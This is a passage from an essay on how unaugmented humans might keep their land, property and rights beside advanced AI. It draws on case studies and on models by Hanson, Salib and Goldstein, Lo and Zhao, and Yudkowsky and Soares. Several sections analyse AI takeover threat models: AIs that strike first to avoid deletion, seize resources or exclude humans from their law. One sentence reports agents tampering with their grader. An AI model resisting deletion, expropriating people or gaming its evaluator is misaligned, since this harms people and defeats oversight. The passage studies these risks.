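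Próspera's legal position shows how hard it is to make a promise of separation last. Honduras granted the zones concessions for 50 years. The investors argue in Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025) that the state guaranteed this stability in several ways and that the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2014. Congress repealed the law in 2022, nine years into the 50-year promise, under a new president who opposed the zones. In September 2024 the court declared the zones' legal basis unconstitutional, as Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reported.

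Próspera ZEDE maintains that the ruling cannot apply to it retroactively and that a trade agreement with the United States still protects it, but its managers prepared for the possibility that they might be wrong. *A Letter from Próspera ZEDE's Technical Secretary Jorge Colindres* asked residents to sign an addition to their contracts that moved as many of the zone's functions as possible to private companies working under ordinary Honduran law.

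The investors' best protection may be a tribunal outside the country. In December 2022 they took Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, and are claiming $10.8 billion, more than a quarter of the country's yearly output. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but a new president, Nasry Asfura, signed its convention again on 6 March 2026, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). On 19 March, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal ruled on Honduras's request that it consider objections to its jurisdiction before anything else. It has not yet decided on compensation.

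A claim of this size makes breaking a promise expensive, like the deposit that some writers want treaty members to pay. The farmers might want a similar guarantee. But many Hondurans think their government had no right to give this one. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected an earlier version of the scheme, and two months later Congress dismissed four of the judges. IISD reports that civil society and Indigenous organisations oppose the return to ICSID because they think it puts foreign capital above collective rights and control of territory. A guarantee strong enough to protect the farmers from a change of government would also bind future voters who never agreed to it. It would be easier to defend if those voters' parents had approved it in a referendum.

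### Peoples who refuse contact

In Honduras the people wanting enhancement were the weaker party, but on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal the weaker party is the islanders, who hunt and fish without regular contact with the outside world. India claims the island and could easily take it by force, but a 1956 law bans visits, and Indian officials watch from a distance under a policy they call "eyes on, hands off".

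From the 1960s to the 1990s, India sought contact with the islanders, sending parties with coconuts and other gifts to win their trust. It dropped its plans for contact after a campaign by local organisations and Survival International, whose *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) recounts the decision. The islanders could not have run such a campaign themselves, so they depended on outsiders who had votes, lawyers and access to newspapers.

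Several people have crossed the boundary since. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore. In 2018 they killed John Chau, an American missionary who had tried repeatedly to make contact. The Latin America Bureau's *Profit seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes* treats his killing as part of a wider pattern of encounters. Indian police arrested the fishermen who had taken Chau there but did not punish the islanders. In March 2025 police arrested another American, who had landed briefly and left a can of cola and a coconut on the beach.

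India's response to the killings is good evidence that it intends to keep its promise. The landings show that even an island is hard to guard. One visitor could destroy the islanders, who probably have no immunity to common diseases. According to Survival International, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon.

Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. AP's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) called this one of the broadest tallies yet. Logging directly threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40% and drug gangs more than 30%. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. Survival International expects more than 90 of the groups to disappear within ten years if these threats continue.

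The researchers defined an uncontacted group as one that avoids outsiders and has no permanent relationship with them, so a group that occasionally meets outsiders can still qualify. They drew on interviews, government records and information from allied organisations. To establish that a group existed, they required either well-tested direct accounts from at least two sources or government-verified evidence. Brazil lists each group separately, even when several probably belong to the same people, while the figures for other countries are estimates of whole peoples. The total of 196 would be higher if groups were counted separately everywhere.

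The count is more reliable than the ten-year forecast, which depends on the judgement of a campaigning organisation with a reason to stress the danger. Still, the forecast is plausible, given how many people have died after earlier contacts.

India's treatment of the Shompen also suggests that its restraint has limits. Most Shompen are uncontacted, and they live on Great Nicobar, where the Indian government plans a huge industrial port. Survival International warns that the project could annihilate them. North Sentinel is small, and nobody has found anything on it worth a comparable investment. The value of the land is probably a large part of why India respects one people's isolation while threatening another's. The farmers' neighbours might also stop leaving them alone if someone found a valuable mineral under the valley.

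Protection can work where somebody enforces it. José Carlos Meirelles, a Brazilian official who guarded one such territory, reported that its population had grown during 20 years of monitoring without contact. Other Indigenous peoples do much of the enforcement. The Guajajara share a forest in north-eastern Brazil with uncontacted Awá, and their patrols have closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that existed when they began. Attackers have killed six patrol members. The Guajajara can use drones and talk to the government, but they also understand why someone would want to stay in the forest.

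*A path to human autonomy* similarly proposes an "intelligence ladder" for a future with enhanced and digital people, in which those at each level can understand the levels just above and below. Slightly enhanced people might then explain the farmers' wishes to much more capable minds, and warn the farmers of dangers they could not recognise. This would require some people to be willing to stay on the lower rungs.

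The anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert Walker argued in 2015 that isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run and that governments should arrange careful contact, with doctors present. Indigenous organisations in Brazil, Paraguay and Peru opposed the proposal in an open letter. Hill and Walker were right that isolation deprives people of medicine. But governments have rarely provided the years of medical care that safe contact would require, and most of the groups have made clear they want outsiders to stay away.

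Freedom to leave is harder to judge. A young islander might prefer a life with antibiotics and schools, but nobody can offer it without the contact that the community refuses. The farmers would be better able to decide whether to leave, as long as they could read about the outside world and visit it.

### How the Amish choose technologies

The Amish have fewer barriers between themselves and everyone else. They trade with their neighbours and choose technologies one by one, asking what each would do to family and community life. Many Amish households keep a telephone in a shed outside the house, so they can call a doctor without having calls interrupt dinner.

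The American state protects this way of life. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected in part because the court had not asked most of the children what they wanted. More than four in five Amish children join the church as adults. They may join because they like the life, but a short education also makes it harder to succeed in any other. Members of such a community can meaningfully consent to stay only if it has taught them enough to live outside it.

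The Amish are safer than the Sentinelese because a government that took Amish land without compensation would alarm every other landowner in the country. Minds that do not need courts might not be alarmed if land were taken from unaugmented humans in the same way.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

Advanced actors could instead leave Earth. They could build on the Moon or among the asteroids without displacing anyone, because nobody lives there permanently. Space is also by far the largest unrestricted domain, although a treaty covers it.

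Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space, including the Moon and the planets, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The article does not mention private owners. Most lawyers think companies cannot own land in space either, because the treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do there, and a title to land means little unless a government recognises it.

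The rules on mining are less clear. A country that lets a company keep the metal from an asteroid has not claimed the asteroid itself. The United States has allowed its citizens to own and sell materials mined from asteroids since 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Companies could therefore use up an asteroid that no country may claim.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty would even complicate setting up a sanctuary, because a government could not claim Mars in order to keep machines off it. Countries would have to agree that none of them would build there, and any member can withdraw from the existing treaty with a year's notice. The treaty also sets no limit on how fast anyone may settle space or how many copies a machine may make of itself. It binds states, and a distant AI settlement that no longer obeyed any state would not be a party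 to it.

### Settlers selected for speed

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked how settlers would behave after competing for a long time to reach new stars. He assumed that they had varied goals, that nobody enforced property rights in unsettled star systems, and that the first to arrive could keep whatever was there. The settlers in his model send out "seeds", or probes, each of which can start a colony. The number of probes from one colony that survive the journey is

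G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources available for launching probes, C is the cost of each probe, and A is the number that must leave for one to arrive. Waiting longer gives a colony more resources and therefore more probes, but it delays their departure.

The next table compares two groups whose stars are 10 light-years apart. Their probes travel at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives.

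| | Hurried settlers | Patient settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Years spent at each star | 50 | 200 |
| Years of flight to the next star | 20 | 20 |
| Probes launched | 10 | 1,000 |
| Probes that survive (G) | 1 | 100 |
| Distance covered in 10,000 years | 1,430 light-years | 455 light-years |

The patient settlers found a hundred times as many new colonies per generation, but the hurried ones reach every distant star first. Hanson concluded that the settlers at the front would be those who travelled at the highest average speed they could sustain. On average, only one probe from each of their colonies would survive, because if two survived, some settlers could leave a little earlier with fewer probes, still replace themselves and get ahead of the rest.

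Settlers who stop to build cathedrals arrive later, so the frontier fills with the descendants of those who did not stop, even if nobody enjoys living this way. This is an evolutionary future of the kind Assadi describes, on a much larger scale. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the dry kindling but leaves the thick trunks, which represent resources that would take too long to exploit.

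*Space races* points to a weakness in the argument: selection needs many generations. In the example, the hurried settlers pass through 143 generations in 10,000 years. If a probe could travel 1,000 light-years before stopping, settlers would cover the same distance in one or two generations, and their behaviour would depend much more on what the first settlers wanted. Hanson also left out the possibility that settlers might coordinate. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial period.

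In a March 1998 mailing-list discussion, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch settlers who had slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. An agreement to settle space slowly would therefore probably have to be in force before the first ships left, while the police could still reach everyone.

### Would a reserved Earth stay safe?

Hanson's model suggests that even if the most competitive actors eventually leave for the stars, they might do a lot of damage to the Earth first. In the two cases where he could work out the best time to leave, settlers with the frontier's preferences should not launch until growth at home has slowed. Before then, they would use whatever in the Solar System could support rapid growth. Unless an effective rule prevented it, this could include the Earth's land, water and metals.

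If the Earth survived that period, distance would give it some protection. The hurried settlers in the table would be 143 light-years away after a thousand years, and any who turned back would lose their place at the front. In Hanson's model, a few untouched places can survive in the quiet region behind the frontier. He suggested that the Solar System might be such a place, which would help to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

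But he also allowed for slower waves of settlers, who would come later for the resources the first wave had ignored. In the same 1998 discussion, Wei Dai suggested that competing regions might put their effort into their borders and leave their interiors mostly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for very long, though he added that someone would have to work out a model to be sure. A planet that early settlers skipped because it took too long to exploit might look worthwhile many thousands of years later.

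Distance would not stop every kind of harm, either, so it would not by itself give a reserved Earth a defensive advantage. A one-kilogram object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3 megatons of explosive, more than 200 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. If someone launched it at the Earth from 10 light-years away, the light from the launch would arrive after 10 years and the object after 20. Unaugmented humans would have at most a decade's warning and might be unable to stop it.

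Unaugmented humans with a planet of their own probably could not guard the space around it, because interstellar travel may be practical only for digital beings, as *A path to human autonomy* suggests. Some advanced actors would have to stay behind to protect the planet, and its people would depend on them much as the Sentinelese depend on India to keep outsiders away from their island.

The guards would give up little by leaving the farmers their sunlight. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the guards could surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave a gap for the farmers' fields. Even a slight concern for the farmers would justify the gap, but guards with no concern for them would have a reason to close it.

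## Shared law and trade between unequal parties

Guards who surrounded the Sun with solar collectors might leave a gap so that light reached the farmers' fields, even if they didn't care about the farmers. The sunlight could be the farmers' legal property, and the guards might need the same property law to keep the peace among themselves. Robin Hanson, whose model of settlers racing to the stars is bleak, thinks humans should rely on this kind of legal protection more than on making AI systems share their values.

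### Law before values

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. An emigrant would want neighbours who traded with her and didn't rob her. She wouldn't look for a country whose people were weak and stupid, and she probably wouldn't study surveys of their values. While robots are about as capable as people, humans should therefore want them to be able and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, humans will be more like people who retire abroad. They will have little to sell, but they can live on their savings as long as the locals respect their property.

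*Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson's reply to sceptical readers, explains why workers don't rob today's pensioners, although they could. Organising the theft would take considerable resources, and participants would have to wonder which group would be next. Pensioners also have children, friends and business partners who would hear of the plan early and resist it.

Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, argues in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* that law works like a promise by nearly everyone to side with the victim whenever a stronger party attacks a weaker one. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit most of the powerful before somebody reports the plot. This difficulty doesn't depend on kindness, so it could exist among machines too. But compassion and conformity also help keep people law-abiding, and machines may have less of both. Grace suggests looking at how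 people treat minorities whom most others wouldn't mind robbing.

Something like this test occurred in the United States in 1942, when the government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. Many had to sell farms and shops within days for very little. Other Americans did not conclude that their own property was in danger, so the fear of being next can be weak when the victims are easy to distinguish from everyone else. The survivors eventually got some legal redress when Congress apologised in 1988 and granted them $20,000 each.

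Hanson wants to prevent such a division. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), he advises humans and robots to live among each other and settle all their disputes through the same institutions. This is awkward for the farmers, who would rather keep machines out of their valley. Even a special law to protect unaugmented humans would mark them as a separate group, and their neighbours could end the protection by repealing that one law. The Amish have partly avoided this problem by keeping their customs separate while holding their land under the same kind of title as everyone else.

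The peace would also have to last a long time as the machines experience it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of brain emulations in which, he hopes, ordinary humans could live as retirees. Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied on Econlib (2016) that emulations would live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% risk of expropriation per generation would add up. At 1,000 years of experience per human year and 25 years per generation, 40 generations would pass each human year. Humans would have an 18% chance of losing their property in the first year and an 87% chance within ten. The risk might fall the longer the system lasted, but it would have to average about 0.013% per generation to keep the ten-year total below 5%.

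### When both sides would rather strike first

Hanson mostly assumes the peace already exists. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) asks how law could help create it. The paper considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with human ones. Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer could delete or retrain it and keep everything it earned, and the police would side with the developer. A system that could reason about this would have a motive to disable humans first, which would give humans a motive to act before it does.

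The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment would change little, because it already expects deletion.

A right not to be deleted could prevent conflict between humans and an AI, but only for some payoffs. Under such a right, humans exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and the AI keeps some amount t of the 5,000 that humans would have gained by attacking. The AI obeys only if t is above 1,000, its payoff from fighting back. Humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone only if 5,000 − t is above 3,000. Neither side attacks, therefore, if t is between 1,000 and 2,000, and Salib and Goldstein use 1,500. But if a successful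 attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no t would work, because even a t of 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone. There is also a commitment problem, since the right lowers humans' payoff and they would be tempted to withdraw it. And humans would be safe only while they kept exploiting the AI, because an AI left alone would do better by attacking.

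Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. Contracts matter most because a trade can benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer could pay 3 for something they value at 6. Without contract law, the buyer is better off taking the goods and not paying, and the seller is better off taking the money and not delivering. Under contract law, a court makes whoever cheats pay, and both sides lose a little in legal costs.

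| Outcome of one trade | Without contract law | With contract law |
|---|---|---|
| Neither keeps the bargain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only the seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the buyer pays | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Both keep the bargain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner would control the courts. But a court can enforce a contract to exchange a vaccine formula for some computing time. Each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can repeat it. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a successful attack. The original game becomes this one:

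| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack remains possible. The more trade is worth, the less trust it requires. If V is the total that a side expects from lasting trade, trading is better than attacking only if the probability that the other side will trade is above 1,000 / (V − 4,000). That threshold is 99.9% at 1,667 trades, a level of certainty almost nobody could have. It falls to 50% at 2,000 trades and about 17% at 3,334. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than conquest.

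The model also leaves out the preference for earlier gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If the two sides trade once a year and discount the future at 5% a year, trading forever is worth only about 60. They would have to trade about 80 times a year to match the 5,000 an attacker gets. The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever it attacks, but a real attacker would keep what it had already earned. It would compare the value of an attack with the value of future trade, so humans have to remain worth trading with.

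Evidence about trade between humans mostly suggests that it reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's largest trading partners.

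AI systems might use their earnings to become so powerful that they no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore refuse them any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to hide what they were doing, and would penalise attempts to gain power even before those attempts caused harm. They think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. This is true within their game, but if people could have kept the AI under control without granting it rights, letting it grow rich would have created a new danger.

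### Trade with a far more productive neighbour

The farmers can still have something to sell to a neighbour whose machines do everything better. Suppose one hour of work produces the following.

| | Cheeses | or batteries | Batteries given up per cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neighbour's machine | 20 | 100 | 5 |

In an hour, the farmer can make 1 cheese or a tenth of a battery, while the neighbour's machine can make 20 cheeses or 100 batteries. The machine is better at both, but each cheese it makes means 5 fewer batteries. If the farmer sells the neighbour a cheese for 1 battery, she gets ten times as many batteries as she could have made in the same hour, and the neighbour ends up with 4 more than if the machine had made the cheese. Economists call this comparative advantage. If the machine improves until it can make 1,000 batteries an hour, but no more cheese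 than before, each cheese it makes means 50 fewer batteries, so the neighbour gains even more by buying from the farmer.

But none of this guarantees that the farmer can live on what she earns. She makes 8 cheeses in an eight-hour day, and the neighbour will pay at most 5 batteries for each, so she earns at most 40 batteries a day. If a battery factory could earn 50 a day from the land and energy she needs to live, her landlord will want 50 a day in rent, which is more than she can pay even though she gains from every cheese she sells.

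Hanson has pointed out that horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed once cars replaced them. Horses could still pull ploughs, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might take all of it and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful if the scarce resource is computer chips, which people don't need in order to live. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It might pay people well to look after its servers, because using chips to steer repair robots would leave fewer for mathematics. That could work while chips were scarce. Once factories could produce plenty of them, the AI would need more electricity and land for them, and it would again be competing for what people need to live. Salib and Goldstein suggest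 that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors, which would help with energy but would not create more land.

### Ownership and transfers

Unlike a horse, a farmer can own her field. She can then lease the land and collect the 50 batteries a day as income, or stay and give up that income. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan says he and Hanson agree that competition from intelligent machines will push wages down to subsistence for humans and machines alike, but that humans will live well because they own much more than their labour. For example, if a machine worker costs $1 a day to run, wages may fall to $1 a day. A person who needs $10 a day can't live on that, but $100,000 of savings earning 5% a year would provide nearly $14 a day.

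Many people have no such savings. A government could give everyone a stake in the machines, or tax their owners and pay everyone an income. Alaska has done a little of both. Since 1982, a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half. The safety of a transfer depends on how much influence its recipients have over the next budget, so people who may lose that influence have more reason to want the capital itself.

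Capital isn't always safe either. When the US government divided up the Osage reservation in Oklahoma in 1906, the tribe kept the oil beneath it in common, and each of its 2,229 enrolled members received a share of the income. By the early 1920s the Osage were among the richest people per head in the world. But federal law let officials and courts treat many of them as incompetent to manage their money, and the guardians appointed for them, usually white businessmen and lawyers, stole much of it. Outsiders could also inherit the shares, and some murdered Osage relatives by marriage. At least two dozen Osage were killed. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting shares from anyone with half or more Osage ancestry.

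The Osage legally owned a valuable asset under the same national law as their neighbours, but their neighbours decided which Osage were fit to use it. Unaugmented humans could face a similar problem if advanced actors ran the courts and considered them unable to understand their own investments. Their shares would probably be safest in large funds that also held powerful owners' savings, because it would be hard to weaken unaugmented humans' claims on such a fund without weakening everyone else's.

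### A law that leaves humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, doubt that AIs would include humans in their law. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that someone who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief. AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. They might not have to guess whom to trust, because they could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a new AI to act for all of them. Humans couldn't take part because we wouldn't be able to tell an honest design from a trick.

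Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. Nobody would expect this arrangement to last, though nobody could predict how it would end. The University of Oxford's lecture notice *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) adds a reason why machines might not need law. People benefit from rules partly because they are biased, forget things and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these weaknesses have less use for rules.

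Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the powerful often leave the weak alone for reasons unrelated to affection or force. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. If unaugmented humans owned 1% of all wealth, seizing and dividing it would make everyone else about 1% richer. That gain would not be worth it if the seizure raised each person's own risk of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. By this reasoning, a small share is harder to defend, but others also gain less by stealing it.

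Assadi supports his argument with the collapse of the Soviet economy between 1918 and 1921, after the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce. But the Bolsheviks attacked nearly everyone's property, and the worry here is about an attack on one group's property. The removal of the Cherokees is a closer parallel. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and the army expelled them in 1838. Assadi argues that this harmed the Americans because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. But the settlers' own titles remained secure and the American economy kept growing, so this case supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than Assadi.

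Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI outruns all the others, if AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly, or if they settle on a rule that only AIs can own property. He puts the chance of a runaway burst of progress from software alone at 5–10%, so the argument is weaker for readers who expect faster progress. He doubts that AI systems could coordinate almost perfectly, for the same reasons he distrusts treaty bots. Differences in sophistication also don't always lead to theft. Amazon, for example, doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, though it is far better organised than he is.

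Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of a total expropriation that benefited the takers. British colonists there suddenly met a people who had very different technology and shared no legal system with them. He concludes that humans would be safer if many kinds of AI joined the economy gradually. Grace agrees that variety would help, because a range of robots and human–machine combinations would blur the line at which the law might stop applying.

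Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, would give AI systems property rights, but his argument would still apply if human labour became worthless. He argues that an AI with savings would have something to lose if the law broke down, and that AIs that owned nothing would share a grievance against humans. He adds that developers would want AI systems that chose to repay their training costs, which would give companies another reason to work on alignment.

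Under this theory, the farmers are in a worse position than most humans because they have deliberately refused the investments, implants and AI business partners that would make them hard to separate from everyone else.

### What happens when AI needs human help

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests the idea with a model of natural selection, in which AI systems reproduce when companies run more copies of the successful ones. Each copy either spends a fraction of its resources on a service to humans or uses everything for its own growth. Mutual benefit alone doesn't favour helpfulness, because helping humans slows a copy's growth and a richer human population also benefits the copies that don't help.

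Helpfulness can spread because of disasters. In each training cycle there is a probability p that some shared failure, such as a flaw in the model or a power shortage, hits every copy in a family at once. Humans then restore some of the copies. If they give priority to the helpful ones, helpfulness works like insurance. Let s be the probability that humans restore a helpful copy, and 1 − s the probability that they restore a selfish one. Let a be the AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the humans' capacity to restore it. When humans offer nothing except restoration, natural selection favours this share of helpful behaviour, or none if the result is negative:

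p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

The table uses p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, values that Lo and Zhao also use.

| Human accuracy (s) | AI's own capacity (a) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Even when humans judge perfectly and AI systems depend on them completely, the systems help only a fifth of the time. Once they can restore themselves about 20% as well as humans can restore them, they stop helping, however well humans judge. If humans also reward helpful copies in normal times, and the extra reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, natural selection favours helping all the time. If human judgement is 95% accurate, the reward would have to be about 11% of what a copy normally earns. This is close to Salib and Goldstein's trade, and it suggests that people should reward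 good service as they receive it instead of counting on gratitude after a disaster.

Lo and Zhao find several ways helpfulness can erode. AI systems may invest in repairing themselves, and they switch abruptly once this protects them better than helping humans does. AI systems that can grow without human help may become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but people who don't check can still enjoy the benefits. Even where some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline. AI that cannot restore itself is less dangerous in this respect, because a shrinking human population would leave it more exposed to disasters and reduce its harmful influence.

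Penalties for selfish behaviour are not a simple solution, because actors still gain from selfishness if the penalties are too weak and have reason to fake compliance or evade inspectors if they are too strong. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

The model is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. It makes the weak assumption that careful checking spreads among humans as an inherited trait, over generations of 25 to 30 years. Real people learn much faster, and a government could pay inspectors from taxes, which would largely solve the problem of people leaving the checking to others. The result about self-repair is harder to dismiss, because AI companies are trying to build systems that need less human help.

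### Would enhanced people have a higher status?

Property law protects only those whom judges recognise as owners. The philosopher Nicholas Agar fears that radical enhancement could put this recognition at risk. In a 2013 paper, he argued that enhancement might create "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary people. Most of us think people matter more than mice, and allow experiments on mice to save human lives. If post-persons ranked above us in a similar way, they might be justified in sacrificing some of us to meet their own serious needs. Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create them, since beings who never exist have no complaint.

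The sociologist James Hughes gave a more hopeful answer in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He argued that rights should belong to persons, biologically human or not, and that democratic governments should make safe enhancements available to everyone. Ronald Bailey, who cited the Amish as proof that people can opt out, adds that political equality never depended on equal abilities. Citizens already differ greatly in strength and intelligence, yet liberal law treats them as equals.

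Hughes and Bailey describe how enhanced people ought to behave. Liberal societies have achieved this across the present range of abilities, but Agar worries about a much wider range. Hughes's proposal to widen access to enhancement would reduce the number of people left behind against their will, but it would not help those who refuse enhancement.

Allen Buchanan examined whether enhancement could give someone a higher moral status in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about right and wrong and answer for their actions has reached it, and greater ability adds nothing to their status, so a brilliant judge has no higher moral status than a slow-witted defendant. Buchanan could not prove that no higher threshold exists, but he thought it hard to say what one would consist of. Agar replied, in effect, that a mouse would find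 it hard to describe personhood too. We may be unable to imagine a higher status, as Agar's reply suggests, but that isn't evidence that one exists.

Buchanan took more seriously the danger that unenhanced people would lose legal rights while keeping equal moral status. Children already have equal moral status, but the law stops them from voting or signing contracts. If enhanced people designed an economy that needed abilities only they had, they might sincerely conclude that everyone else required a guardian. The Osage had guardians even though no real difference in ability justified them, and a real difference would make the abuse harder to challenge. One safeguard would be to define legal competence by a fixed standard, such as understanding an ordinary lease, so that the requirement did not rise with the abilities of the most capable. Courts could then require the stronger party to explain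 a complicated contract in terms the weaker one could understand, as many already do for consumers.

### Does abundance make sharing cheap?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI could make everyone so rich that fighting over shares would be foolish. He calls this goal "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

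Suppose two powers own 50 units each, and each tenfold increase in wealth adds one point to an owner's satisfaction. A power that seizes everything doubles its wealth and gains 0.3 points. If it loses the fight and ends up with 1 unit, it loses 1.7 points. Fighting is therefore worthwhile only if the power has more than an 85% chance of winning. Now suppose that cooperation would multiply total wealth by 1,000. Compared with what each power has now, an equal share would add 3 points and the whole would add 3.3, so seizing everything would gain only a tenth more than sharing. If losing still left the power with 1 unit, it would need a 94% chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile, even if the war destroyed nothing.

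Including the farmers would cost very little, because ten units for them, a tenth of all present wealth, would be only a ten-thousandth of the future total.

This argument depends on each extra unit of resources mattering less than the one before. That is roughly true of people who want food, medicine and comfort. But an AI that wanted as many prime numbers as possible would value the last unit as much as the first. It would consider owning everything twice as good as owning half, however large the total.

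Some things also stay scarce among people. Hanson's example is a house with a sea view, and high status is scarcer still, since only one family can be the richest in town. Security stays scarce too. If two rivals each become a thousand times richer, each can afford a thousand times as many weapons, and neither is any safer. World output per person has grown more than tenfold since 1820, a period that includes both world wars. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger for the farmers' food and medicine than for their land, because neighbours who could easily afford to feed them might still want the hill above the valley for a radar station.
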